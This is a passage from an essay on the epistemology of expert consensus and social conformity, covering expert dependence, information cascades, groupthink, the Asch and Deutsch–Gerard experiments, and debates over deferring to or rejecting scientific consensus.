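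Agreement can also be unpredictable and still add no evidence. Barnett describes a version of the exam in which Chad rolls a die, writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six, and copies her otherwise. Nobody can be certain what he will write, and he is right more often than not, but once the student has seen Beth's answer, Chad's answer gives him information only about the die. Goldman's formula handles this case more directly. Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong, so the bracket is 1. I think Goldman's ratio is the better measure of what an opinion adds. Barnett's contribution, I think, is to show that the probabilities in that ratio depend on what the listener knows, and that experts can be dependent without having influenced each other.

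An opinion may also depend on a whole group. Suppose Dawn asks three independent friends, each right 80% of the time, and adopts the most common answer. She will be right about 90% of the time, more often than any of them. But someone who already knows what the three friends think learns nothing more from her answer. Similarly, a medical guideline that summarizes the views of a dozen specialists may be the best single source on a drug, but it shouldn't count as a thirteenth opinion alongside theirs.

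Dependence between experts can even make their agreement stronger evidence. Two cardiologists might each be right about 80% of drugs but have complementary skills, so that they never make the same mistake. They would both be right about 60% of drugs and disagree about the other 40%, so whenever they agreed, they would be right. Barnett admits that such an extreme case is unlikely, but a milder version isn't. Endorsements of the drug from a statistician and a heart surgeon may be better evidence than endorsements from two statisticians.

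### Errors that experts share

Most experts share some sources of error and have others of their own. When they estimate a quantity, such as the percentage by which a drug lowers mortality, a simple formula can measure how much evidence their agreement adds.

Suppose k experts each give an estimate, and their errors are normally distributed with the same variance σ². Suppose also that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of the k estimates then has an error variance of

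(σ² / k) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

The average of n independent estimates has an error variance of σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the k actual ones:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Even with a correlation of 0.2, 100 experts are equivalent to only 100 / 20.8, or about 5, independent ones. A thousand experts would still be equivalent to about 5. The equivalent number never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation, because averaging removes the errors specific to each person but not the error they all share. If the main trials of the drug enrolled unusually young patients, everyone who relies on those trials will be wrong in the same direction. Twelve cardiologists with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.75 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to fewer than 2.

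The formula doesn't apply exactly to yes-or-no verdicts, and nobody knows r precisely. But it shows why adding similar experts soon stops helping, and why it can be better to look for a few experts whose errors have different causes.

Money is one cause of error that experts can share. Goldman cites a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that compared published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to test more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole difference. Still, someone who reads twenty favourable reports would want to know whether companies paid for all of them.

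### Information cascades

Experts who decide one after another can also end up agreeing on the basis of weak evidence. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of this process, which is now called an information cascade.

Suppose a line of doctors must decide in turn whether to prescribe a new drug. Each starts at even odds that prescribing it is right and gets one private piece of evidence from her own patients, which points to the right answer two times in three. Favourable evidence therefore doubles the odds, and unfavourable evidence halves them. Each doctor can see what the earlier doctors chose, but not what their patients showed. If the evidence as a whole is balanced, she goes by her own patients.

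1. The first doctor has only her own evidence to go on. Her patients do well, so she prescribes the drug, and everyone behind her can infer that her evidence was favourable.
2. The second doctor prescribes too if his patients do well. If they do badly, his evidence and hers cancel out, and he breaks the tie by not prescribing. So his choice also reveals what his evidence was.
3. Suppose both have prescribed. The third doctor knows of two favourable pieces of evidence, which make the odds 4 to 1. If her own patients do badly, the odds fall to 2 to 1, but these still favour the drug. She will prescribe it whatever her patients show.
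4. The fourth doctor can work this out, so he learns nothing from the third doctor's choice. He is in the same position that she was in, and he prescribes as well. So does everyone after him.

If the first two doctors choose differently, their evidence cancels out and the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade begins as soon as two more doctors have made one choice than the other.

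When a hundred doctors in a row have prescribed the drug, only the first two choices carried any information, so a patient should be 80% confident that the drug works. If the doctors had announced their patients' results as well as their choices, the majority of the hundred results would have given the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

None of the doctors made a mistake. The third doctor had an 80% chance of being right if she followed the first two, and a 67% chance if she went by her own patients. She was following the evidence rather than trying to please anyone, since she would have ignored the first two doctors if she had known they were guessing. So the doctors can all follow the evidence and still reach a consensus that is hardly any better supported than the opinion of one good cardiologist.

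A cascade is also easy to overturn. If a new trial gives evidence against the drug with a likelihood ratio of 9, the odds go from 4 to 1 in its favour to 9 to 4 against it. The next doctor should then refuse to prescribe it, however many doctors prescribed it before her. If a hundred doctors had independently favoured the drug, one trial would barely matter.

Coady thinks that cascades show what is right in Goldman's principle, although he also gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. In practice, an outsider can't easily tell a cascade from a hundred experts reaching the same conclusion independently. A language model that has read a thousand articles recommending the drug has the same difficulty, and experiments are needed to find out whether models discount such repetition.

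In the early twentieth century, the eminent French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays. Several other French physicists then claimed to have observed them, and the theory became widely accepted in France, though N-rays don't exist. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén treats this as a bandwagon effect and suggests that Blondlot's standing caused it. Unlike the doctors in the model, these physicists reported observations of their own, so an outsider had even less reason to suspect that they were following anyone.

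### Consensus under pressure

The doctors in the cascade all wanted to find the right answer. Soviet biologists who endorsed Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation had another reason to agree, because those who didn't endorse it risked being sent to the Gulag. If nearly all of them would have endorsed the theory whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio of their agreement was close to 1.

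Pressure can be much gentler than this. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a consensus report on the biological effects of radiation. The historian John Beatty argues that the geneticists who drafted it hid serious disagreement about safe doses, because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty. Miller discusses both cases in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, where he asks when an outsider who can't check a claim may infer that it is true from the fact that experts agree. He answers that the outsider may do so when the experts' knowledge is the best explanation of their agreement. He gives three conditions that make this likely, each of which a community can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

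The experts must agree about the same thing, a condition Miller calls social calibration. In 1994 a United Nations conference in Cairo produced a consensus document on population and development. According to a study Miller cites, the parties reached consensus partly by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different interpretations. If so, there was no single claim they all accepted for an outsider to infer. Miller requires experts to share standards of evidence, a formalism (such as a common set of equations), and a basic picture of what exists. The philosopher Steve Fuller objects that people can share all this and still understand a theory in incompatible ways. Miller replies with the example of quantum mechanics, where physicists disagree deeply about what the equations imply about reality but accept the same equations and make the same predictions. The consensus covers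 the predictions, and an outsider should infer no more. This seems a good answer for physics, but fields without a precise formalism can't separate what experts agree on from what they dispute as clearly.

Next, different kinds of evidence must seem to support the same conclusion, which Miller calls apparent consilience. An earlier account, by the philosopher Aviezer Tucker, required the experts themselves to be varied, because a large and mixed group is unlikely to agree unless its members know something. Miller thinks the history of stomach ulcers shows that this isn't enough. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, although bacteria cause most of them. The mistake lasted for several unrelated reasons. A prominent scientist had published a study in 1954 that seemed to refute the bacterial theory, and the theory's supporters had lower status.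 Physiologists believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies made more from selling antacids for a chronic illness than they would from a single course of antibiotics. Different biases can therefore lead different people to the same error, so an outsider should ask whether the evidence is varied, as well as the experts.

Miller requires only that the evidence seem to converge, because scientists have no agreed method for combining different kinds of evidence. Two ways of weighing the same trials may give different answers. But he also requires that the experts haven't ignored or suppressed contrary evidence, which is hard for outsiders to check. Someone who wanted to mislead outsiders would try to make the evidence seem to converge.

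That is why Miller adds social diversity. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't raise the risk of lung cancer. Population studies find no link, and chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in open air. Then it emerges that tobacco companies funded all the studies. Knowledge no longer best explains the agreement, although nothing in the studies has changed. Miller would want the consensus to include researchers without ties to the industry, and non-smokers as well as smokers.

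One objection is that science produced many good theories while it excluded women and most of the world's population. Miller answers that diversity comes in degrees, and that some of those theories were less secure than people thought. For example, researchers long overlooked the active role of the egg in fertilisation, which the anthropologist Emily Martin attributes to their stereotypes about men and women. Miller also compares diversity to randomisation in a clinical trial, because both guard against influences that nobody has thought of. The comparison is only partly convincing, because randomisation balances unknown influences by letting chance decide which patient gets which treatment, and chance doesn't decide who becomes a cardiologist. A panel could be mixed in every way its organisers thought to check and still consist of people who all trained under the same theory.

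### Why a few dissenters can help

Dellsén argues that a consensus is often more convincing when some experts dissent than when none do. In one well-known study, 97.1% of the climate science abstracts that took a position on human-caused global warming endorsed it, while 1.9% rejected it and 1.0% expressed uncertainty. Dellsén thinks this is plausibly better evidence for a layperson than 100% endorsement would have been.

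His reason is that complete agreement is a sign of groupthink, in which a majority forms and virtually everyone else adopts its view without looking at the evidence. The later opinions would then be worthless as evidence, like those of a guru's followers. Unanimity is much more likely under groupthink than among people who think for themselves, since even good scientists sometimes reject true theories.

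A simplified version of his example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose Martin knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory and, given this, is 50% confident that it is true. He thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 experts has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. With groupthink, there is a 50% chance that all 100 accept it and a 5% chance that exactly 95 do, whether or not the theory is true.

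If the theory is true and people think for themselves, all 49 will accept it only about 0.6% of the time. The probability of unanimity is therefore about 0.0107 if the theory is true (0.005 from groupthink and 0.0057 from independent judgement) and 0.005 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 2, and Martin should be 68% confident. Exactly 45 acceptances should make him more than 99% confident, because that result has a probability of about 0.184 if the theory is true and 0.0005 if it is false. Groupthink seemed unlikely at first, but the possibility matters a great deal when the only other explanation of unanimity is that 49 fallible people all happened to get it right.

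Dellsén doesn't claim that dissent always helps. If experts are practically certain to be right, as they are about whether the Earth is round, their unanimity needs no special explanation. He also proves a more general result. If experts who think for themselves would practically never reach either kind of agreement on a false theory, then consensus is stronger evidence than unanimity exactly when

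P(consensus | true theory, no groupthink) / P(unanimity | true theory, no groupthink) > P(consensus | groupthink) / P(unanimity | groupthink)

He answers the objection that such assumptions are unrealistic by saying that they serve only to isolate the factors that matter, as idealised models do elsewhere in science.

A more serious difficulty is that the value of dissent as evidence depends on its source. Dellsén says that the consensus on climate science should become more credible when opponents find and promote individual sceptics. But suppose an industry pays five of 100 experts to dissent, and would have paid them whatever their colleagues thought. Their dissent doesn't show that the other 95 were free to disagree. Those 95 are unanimous, and Martin has as much reason to suspect them of groupthink as he would have had without the five. Dissent supports a consensus only when it shows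 that the community lets people make up their own minds, so Martin needs to know why the dissenters disagree as well as how many there are.

### Why experts should lean less on one another

Martin can't assess the trials as well as a cardiologist, so it is reasonable for him to rely on what cardiologists say. It may be just as reasonable for cardiologists to rely on each other. Zagzebski, who defends pre-emption, argues that someone who trusts her own judgement must, to be consistent, trust other people who are just as able and careful. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, grants that this may be right about what an expert should *believe*, but he thinks experts should be less influenced by their colleagues' verdicts when they speak as experts.

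Dellsén explains this with the example of a second opinion. A patient asks another doctor to look at his symptoms and test results. She knows what the first doctor concluded, and if she respects that doctor, it probably affects what she believes. But the patient wants to know what she makes of the results themselves, so she sets the first diagnosis aside and reports her own. Dellsén calls the view she adopts for this purpose expert acceptance, to distinguish it from her belief.

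The three cardiologists from the start show what a listener gains from this. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Suppose they compare conclusions in private and all announce the majority view. Each will then be right about 90% of the time, but because they always agree, Martin can never be more than about 90% confident in a verdict. If they report their own readings instead, they will be unanimous about 52 drugs in 100, and he can be 98.5% confident in those verdicts. They will split two to one on the other 48, where he should be 80% confident in the majority. If he follows the majority, he will be right equally often overall, but he can now tell which verdicts are safer and when another trial would be worth running.

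Dellsén's ideal of autonomy allows experts to learn from each other. A cardiologist may change her mind because a colleague shows her a flaw in a trial, as long as she evaluates the flaw herself. Discussion often improves a group's judgement. Miller objects to Goldman's emphasis on independence for this reason, and points out that large groups of scientists can divide up the work and achieve more than people working alone. Discussion makes experts' errors more alike, but it can also make them rarer, so a panel that loses some independence may still be more reliable. Even in separate rooms, ten cardiologists with the same training who read the same trials may all miss the same flaw. Dellsén claims only that autonomy is valuable other things being equal, and accepts that something else, such as the need for a quick decision, can outweigh it.

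In *Consensus versus Unanimity* he suggests that scientists who talk to the public should usually describe the state of opinion in their field and keep their individual views to themselves. But if every cardiologist describes the same consensus, their statements together give no more evidence than one of them would, and if none of them reports her own reading of the evidence, there is no distribution of opinion to describe. The advice in his two papers is consistent if a cardiologist gives her own reading when someone surveys the field, and quotes the survey's results when a patient or a reporter asks what cardiologists think.

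## Agreeing to be right and agreeing to be accepted

At a hospital meeting, three senior cardiologists say that a heart drug works, and a junior doctor then says so too. She may have taken their opinions as evidence, or she may have wanted to avoid looking foolish in front of them. Psychologists have tried since the 1950s to separate these motives by experiment, and researchers now use the same distinction to study language models.

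*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) introduced the usual terms for two ways in which people affect each other's answers. Informational influence leads someone to accept what others say "as evidence about reality". Normative influence leads her to conform to others' positive expectations, which create good feeling when she meets them and alienation when she doesn't. The expectations can also be her own, since people feel guilty when they fall short of standards they have set themselves.

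The two usually occur together, but each can occur alone. The junior doctor might endorse the drug while privately thinking it useless, or she might believe a rival who says it works, despite having no wish to agree with him. Deutsch and Gerard point out that even a measuring instrument can have informational influence. Someone who misjudges two lines in an optical illusion may well change her mind when a reliable instrument gives a different answer, though she isn't seeking its approval.

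The term "conformity" can also cover much more. RACHEL's textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* includes everything from unconscious imitation to obedience to people who have direct control over us. If the head of the department orders the junior doctor to prescribe the drug, she may obey because he can dismiss her, without taking the order as evidence or caring whether he likes her. If she picks up her colleagues' way of pronouncing the drug's name without noticing, she is imitating them without learning anything about the drug or seeking anyone's approval.

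### Asch's lines

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on conformity in the early 1950s. A participant had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, and the right answer was easy to see. Everyone else in the room was secretly working with Asch. In 12 of the 18 rounds, they all announced the same wrong answer before the participant answered aloud. Nobody ordered him to agree, and Asch described the others as "a group of equals", so obedience probably doesn't explain his answers.

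Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Group Behavior* reports that 76% of participants who judged lines in a group gave the majority's wrong answer at least once. People who judged the lines without a group averaged well under one error each.

In *Group Pressure and the Modification of Judgments*, Asch (1952) calls the interviews he held with participants straight after the experiment an indispensable source of evidence. De Cruz discusses a later analysis by Hodges and Geyer, who note that participants hadn't come to see the lines differently. They were confident that the majority was wrong, and sometimes agreed with it anyway. Some of those who disagreed apologised to the others. Hodges and Geyer think participants were trying to respect the truth while showing that they had listened and weren't difficult people. This looks like normative influence, though a participant who had been unsure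 might afterwards prefer to say he was being polite.

Deutsch and Gerard thought that Asch's set-up also created strong informational influence. The participant knew that the question had one correct answer and that everybody was looking at the same lines, and the others seemed to be trying to get it right. If he hadn't been able to see the lines himself, he might have trusted their unanimous answer completely. He was in conflict only because his own eyes, which he also trusted, gave him a different one. *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias* goes further and suggests that information was the main cause of the conformity. On this account, the others' answers biased the participant toward the wrong line from the start, and he needed time to overcome that bias. Because people were watching, he may have answered too quickly. This is a conjecture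 based on a different experiment, but it shows that a public mistake on an easy question need not be deliberate.

### Taking away the audience

Deutsch and Gerard made the answers anonymous to reduce normative influence. They tested 101 students at New York University on two series of 18 line judgements. In one series the lines stayed in view, and in the other the students answered from memory. The majority was wrong on 24 of the 36 judgements.

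In the face-to-face version, a student sat with three of the experimenters' accomplices. In the anonymous version, partitions separated four real students, who answered by pressing buttons. An accomplice controlled the lights that supposedly showed each student the others' answers. A third version added a prize. Deutsch and Gerard told these students that their group was one of twenty, and that each member of the five groups with the fewest errors would win two tickets to a Broadway play. Other students wrote down their answers before seeing anyone else's, either on an erasable pad that nobody else would see or on a signed sheet that they would hand in.

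The table gives the average number of times that a student repeated the majority's mistake.

| Condition | Lines in view | From memory | Total (out of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 2.77 | 3.15 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with group prize | 5.60 | 6.87 | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on erasable pad | 1.63 | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on signed sheet | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.38 |

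Anonymity removed only about a sixth of the errors. If it had eliminated normative influence, most of the conformity in the face-to-face version would have been informational. But questionnaires showed that many students hadn't realised the others couldn't identify them, so the experiment probably understates how much of the conformity was normative.

The group prize more than doubled the errors, even though it rewarded accuracy and a student who repeated the group's mistake made the group less likely to win. Deutsch and Gerard attribute the increase to normative influence. Seven of the fifteen students spontaneously mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, while nobody in the ordinary anonymous condition did. But the prize may also have given the others a reason to be careful, and so made their answers better evidence. If so, some of the increase in errors came from informational influence.

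Students who first wrote down their answer conformed much less, even when nobody else would see what they had written. Deutsch and Gerard think that students felt some pressure to be true to their own judgement, especially when they had to hand in a signed sheet. But they also note that the pad they wrote on kept students from misremembering their first judgement. A student with a reliable record of her own judgement has better evidence, so this comparison also mixes the two influences.

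Later researchers have often compared public answers with private ones. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* warns of a possible confound when a participant answers privately while the supposed other participants answer aloud. This removes her audience, but it also treats her differently from everyone else. Still, private conformity can be substantial. Wright, Memon and colleagues, in *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, describe a 2008 memory study that found large conformity effects in both secret and public answers.

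### Paying people to be right

If people conform only to be accepted, a reward for correct answers should make them conform less. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, found that such a reward reduced conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard.

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Importance of the Task* (2016) describes an experiment in which participants saw a photograph of one person and then had to pick that person out of a line-up of four. On 26 rounds, two accomplices answered first and gave the same wrong answer. In the easy version, participants saw the first photograph for five seconds and the line-up for ten. In the hard version, they saw them for half a second and one second respectively. The experimenters told some participants that the task was an important measure of eyewitness ability and that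 the most accurate would receive $20. They told the others that it was only a pilot study and didn't matter much.

An example shows why the hard task could have this effect. Suppose that after a half-second glimpse each witness picks the right face half the time, and that mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other three faces. Two witnesses choose face 2, and a third thinks it was face 4. The probability of these three answers is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/24 if face 2 is right, and 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/72 if face 4 is right. Allowing for the small chance that it was neither, the third witness has a 64% chance of being right if she agrees with the others and a 21% chance if she stays with face 4, so she should agree with them if she wants to be accurate.

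On the easy task, suppose she makes a mistake once in 1,000 rounds, and there is a 1% chance that the other two will agree on a wrong face, perhaps because they are joking or have misunderstood the instructions. If they contradict her, she is about ten times as likely to be right as they are, so she should stick to her answer.

A simple rule combines this reasoning with the wish to be accepted. Write V for what a correct answer is worth to her and C for what she gains socially by agreeing. She agrees when

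V × (chance that the others are right − chance that she is right) + C > 0

C, the value she places on agreeing, can be negative, for instance if she dislikes copying people. In the pilot study V, the value of being right, is close to zero, so C determines whether she agrees. On the easy task in that study, someone who values agreement at $2 will go along with an answer she knows is wrong. If being right is worth $10 to her, agreeing would cost her about $8 in accuracy, so she will disagree. On the hard task, someone who would pay $2 to avoid copying will give her own answer in the pilot study. If being right is worth $10 to her, agreeing gains her about $4 in accuracy, so she will agree.

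Wright and colleagues interpret the results similarly. They think people conformed on the easy task mainly to be accepted, and on the hard task mainly because they didn't trust their own memories. But participants who could win $20 also heard that the task was important, so the experiment didn't vary payment alone. It also doesn't show that everyone on the hard task conformed to be accurate. It isolates the effect of making accuracy matter more, which could increase conformity only if people thought the others might be right, or at least felt less able to rely on themselves.

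This result makes it harder to detect conformity by changing rewards. Baron's participants on the hard task saw the same photographs and heard the same answers whether or not they could win money, yet they agreed more when they could. The prize therefore caused some of their agreement, even though it rewarded accuracy. An experimenter needs to distinguish a reward for being right from a reward for agreeing, because someone who agrees more when offered a prize for accuracy may be taking the others' evidence more seriously.

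The difference between agreeing to be right and agreeing to be accepted also helps explain the effect of Deutsch and Gerard's group prize. Students offered the prize made about twice as many errors, even when the lines were in plain view and a stronger wish to be accurate should have reduced conformity. A feeling of obligation to the group is probably the better explanation, at least for those judgements.

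In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) replicated Asch's experiment with 210 participants and paid some of them for correct answers. According to FORRT's *Conformity*, those to be paid were chosen at random, and each participant sat with five accomplices and judged ten sets of lines of varying difficulty. Participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time without payment, which is close to what Asch found, and 25% of the time with it.

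The drop of eight percentage points suggests that participants could often see the right answer but gave the wrong one until it cost them money. The remaining errors are harder to interpret, because some participants may have cared more about agreeing than about the payment, while others may have doubted their eyes. The lines also varied in difficulty, so payment may have increased conformity on the hardest ones while reducing it on the others, which an average would not show.

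Franzen and Mader also found a conformity rate of 38% for political opinions, where an experimenter can't pay for correct answers because there is no agreement on what they are. One trait they measured, the need for social approval, had no convincing relation to how much people conformed, even though one would expect it to predict normative conformity. This is some evidence against a purely normative explanation, but people may not describe their own need for approval accurately.

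### Changing what the others know

Experimenters can test for informational influence more directly by keeping the audience and rewards the same and changing how much the others seem to know. Wright and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of people looked at several pictures. The experimenters told each participant that she had seen a picture for either half as long or twice as long as her partner. Participants who thought they had seen it for less time were more likely to believe their partner. The partner's approval was presumably worth about the same either way, so the difference is good evidence that people were weighing what their partner could know.

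In another experiment, students watched a video of someone stealing a phone and then tried to identify the thief in a line-up that didn't include him. The experimenters told them that either 97% or 4% of some earlier witnesses had chosen the same person. Agreement made the students more confident when the witnesses were supposedly police officers, whom students believed to have good memories, but made no difference when they were supposedly schoolchildren. This pattern fits following the evidence, because the students' confidence depended on how reliable they thought the witnesses were. However, this comparison isolates reliability less well than the one with viewing times, since police officers also have more authority than children.

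Expertise and authority are especially hard to separate in medicine. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* gives the example of an assistant who follows a senior physician's advice, perhaps because the physician knows more and perhaps because she has power over him. It credits Schöbel and colleagues with a method, based on information cascades, that measures how much weight people give to public advice compared with their own private information. An experimenter who sets the reliability of both can calculate how much weight the advice deserves. If people give it more weight than that, information alone doesn't explain their agreement, though they may be bad at the calculation.

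### Whether the brain treats them differently

Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022) argue in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity* that the two influences work through different processes in the brain. If they are right, the distinction between the two is more than a convenient way of sorting experiments.

*Social learning across adolescence*, however, describes it as unclear whether conforming for information and conforming for approval share a mechanism. Two brain areas involved in learning from rewards, the posterior medial frontal cortex and the striatum, become active when people discover that a group disagrees with them and then conform. Some researchers took this to mean that conforming is a form of reward learning. A later study found that conforming and reward learning activate these areas in different patterns, which suggests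 that conforming is a different process. But that doesn't establish that conforming for information differs from conforming for approval.

Even if the two mechanisms are distinct, a brain scan can't easily settle why the junior doctor agreed with her colleagues. Both may be active at once, and experimenters can match either influence to a pattern of brain activity only if they already know which condition produces it. They depend on behavioural comparisons like the ones above to know this, so any influences those comparisons fail to separate will also be mixed in the scan results.

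### Why people reject a consensus

The same two motives appear in the dispute about people who reject an expert consensus. Levy (2017), in *Due deference to denialism*, argues that many of them defer reasonably, but to the wrong people.

He first rejects the explanation that climate sceptics are ignorant or reason badly. American liberals who know more science and reason more reflectively are more likely to accept the consensus on climate change, but conservatives who do are less likely to accept it. Sceptics who know a lot of science are also quite good at identifying what climate scientists believe about particular questions, such as the effects of carbon dioxide.

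Levy thinks the difference lies in whom people trust. From early childhood, people look for signs that a speaker is competent and means them well, and they treat shared politics or religion as a sign of goodwill. Once climate change became a political issue, conservatives began to see anyone who said that humans cause it as being on the other side. They may recognise that climate scientists are competent and still not trust them. They defer instead to people who seem knowledgeable and friendly, and who got their views from a few dissenting scientists or from non-experts. Liberals use the same signs and end up trusting the scientific mainstream. Levy says they are luckier but doesn't think they are more rational.

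Bayes' rule supports part of this. Martin gave the cardiologist's endorsement less weight when he thought the manufacturer might be paying her. A conservative who thinks climate scientists would blame humans whatever the data showed should likewise give their agreement little weight. But his rejection is reasonable only if his suspicion is. If his only ground for distrusting scientists about climate change is that they say humans cause it, no scientist could persuade him, however good her evidence. De Cruz raises the related objection that Levy doesn't explain how a factual belief comes to mark someone as hostile.

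De Cruz thinks the need to belong explains it. Sharing a group's beliefs makes a member less likely to break its norms and be punished for it, and helps the group get along. Shared beliefs also set the group apart from others, as when early Christians who accepted the doctrine of the Trinity used it to distinguish themselves from Christians who didn't. A belief can bring these advantages even if it is false. De Cruz accepts that people also care about truth, and thinks both motives are at work.

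Much of the evidence fits both accounts. In one study, Mormon students who took a biology course from an openly religious professor ended it with fewer creationist beliefs than those whose professor wasn't openly religious. Levy can say that the students trusted the religious professor's goodwill, while De Cruz can say that the professor showed them they could accept evolution and still belong.

Some findings fit Levy's view better. He cites research in which corrections of false claims about President Obama's health care reform worked on both liberals and conservatives when conservatives made them. Liberals apparently found these speakers credible because the speakers had a political motive to say the opposite. Anyone judging reliability should give extra weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interests. A wish to belong can't easily explain why a speaker from the other side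 would be especially convincing.

De Cruz's strongest evidence is that people sometimes agree with a source they think is wrong, as some of Asch's participants did. Levy's account can't explain this, because it treats group membership as a guide to reliability. But these participants said the majority was right without believing it, and De Cruz needs to explain what people believe. Another finding she cites has the same problem. American Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions about the economy under past presidents, but the gap shrinks when they are paid for correct answers. So some of them had been giving their party's answer without being convinced of it, and the effect of payment doesn't explain why the rest believed what they did.

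De Cruz also cites a study of news sources popular with Republicans. Their sceptical coverage of climate change seldom relied on supposed experts, while the share of coverage presenting Republican positions against climate change rose from 25% under the first President Bush to over 40% in Obama's second term. She argues that people who cared only about accuracy would have looked for speakers who at least appeared to be experts. Levy could reply that Republicans may think their own politicians are competent enough and much more likely to be honest with them.

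De Cruz proposes an experiment to decide between the two accounts. People would hear about a controversial political issue from an expert in their own group or in another group, and they would have to see both experts as equally competent and well disposed towards them. If group membership matters only as a sign of reliability, as Levy thinks, they should believe the two experts equally, but if belonging matters in its own right, they should believe the outsider less.

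It would be hard to ensure that people saw the experts as equally well-meaning, since Levy argues that group membership itself affects how well-meaning someone seems. Using a question on which nobody has a motive to deceive would partly solve this. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication of Asch's experiment with 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, in which participants conformed more to a majority from their own group than to one from another group. People from another group have little reason to lie about the length of a line, so the result slightly favours De Cruz. But participants may have answered as they did only because others were listening. A better version would have participants rate how accurate they expected each group to be, then answer in secret with money at stake. If they still sided with their own group more often than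 their ratings justified, Levy's account would be incomplete.

The experiment would be just as informative with people who accept the scientific consensus. Levy notes that conservatives have lost trust in science since the 1970s, and he thinks liberals could lose it too if the politics changed. Liberals would then become less confident in the consensus even if scientists were as reliable as ever. Their deference depends on signs of reliability, and at present those signs happen to point to the right people.

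## What is left of the contrast once deference is rational

If it is often rational to believe what the experts believe, there may seem to be no difference left between following the evidence and conforming. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Agreement among experts is evidence that they are right.
2. Someone without better evidence should therefore agree with them.
3. A conformist also agrees with them, because agreeing brings approval.
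4. So the fact that someone agrees with the experts doesn't show whether she is following the evidence or conforming.
5. So there is no real difference between the two.

The first premise is false for some experts, such as the biologists who endorsed Lysenko, but the argument depends only on the cases where it is true. In those cases, the second premise is hard to deny.

The third premise is less secure than it looks. If three independent cardiologists each say they are 80% confident that a heart drug works, someone who follows the evidence should be about 98.5% confident, as in the earlier example, while a conformist would say 80%. So the two can give different answers from the start, though both would say yes if asked only whether the drug works. If the cardiologists instead issue a joint statement that they are 95% confident, the conformist and the person who follows the evidence may well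 both say 95%.

So the fourth step is often correct, but the fifth doesn't follow from it. Miller mentions a broken watch that happens to show the right time. A working watch would look the same at that moment, so telling them apart would require looking again later.

Research on directional motives, which are wishes to reach a particular conclusion, suggests that looking again may not always help. Political scientists try to detect these motives, but *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows that for anyone who has them, we can imagine a person without them who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence (a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent").

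For example, one doctor would put the odds that the drug works at 1 to 4 if he had nothing to gain, but his wish to please his department multiplies them by 4. A second doctor has no such wish and starts at even odds. Both doctors now have the same odds, and they will still agree after any trial. A favourable trial that triples the odds takes both to 3 to 1, and an unfavourable trial that cuts the odds to a third takes both to 1 to 3.

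So we can't tell whether someone has a directional motive by comparing how people respond to the same information, or rule one out by finding a Bayesian explanation for his beliefs. But the two doctors match only while the first one's motive stays the same. If he moves to a hospital where nobody cares what he thinks of the drug, his odds after the favourable trial fall to 3 to 4, while the second doctor's stay at 3 to 1. Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* reports that scholars now mostly agree that an experiment has to manipulate the motive itself, but argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly.

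In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) vary the order in which people receive information, including real endorsements of ballot propositions. Order shouldn't affect a Bayesian's final belief. But if an endorsement gives someone a motive to read other information differently, her final belief may depend on whether she sees the endorsement first. One could give some doctors the cardiologists' verdict before they read a trial and others the verdict afterwards. A difference between the groups would suggest that the verdict had affected how they read the trial. It wouldn't prove a motive, since people also give too much weight to first impressions. The test would also miss a doctor who ignored the trial and repeated the verdict, because the order wouldn't change her answer.

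### Reasons to believe and reasons to agree

Suppose a panel of twelve senior cardiologists says that a drug works, and two junior doctors who work with them agree. Alice agrees because such panels are usually right, and Ben agrees because he wants the panel's approval.

Philosophers distinguish epistemic reasons for belief, which bear on whether a claim is true, from practical reasons, which concern the benefits of believing it. The panel's verdict is an epistemic reason to believe that the drug works, while the prospect of a promotion for agreeing is a practical one, since it doesn't make the drug any more likely to work.

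Evidentialists such as Derek Parfit think that only epistemic reasons are genuine reasons for belief, and that practical reasons are of the wrong kind. Lee replies in *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism* that evidentialists can still face a real dilemma between what is epistemically and what is practically rational. Pragmatists go further and hold that the benefits of a belief can be genuine reasons for it.

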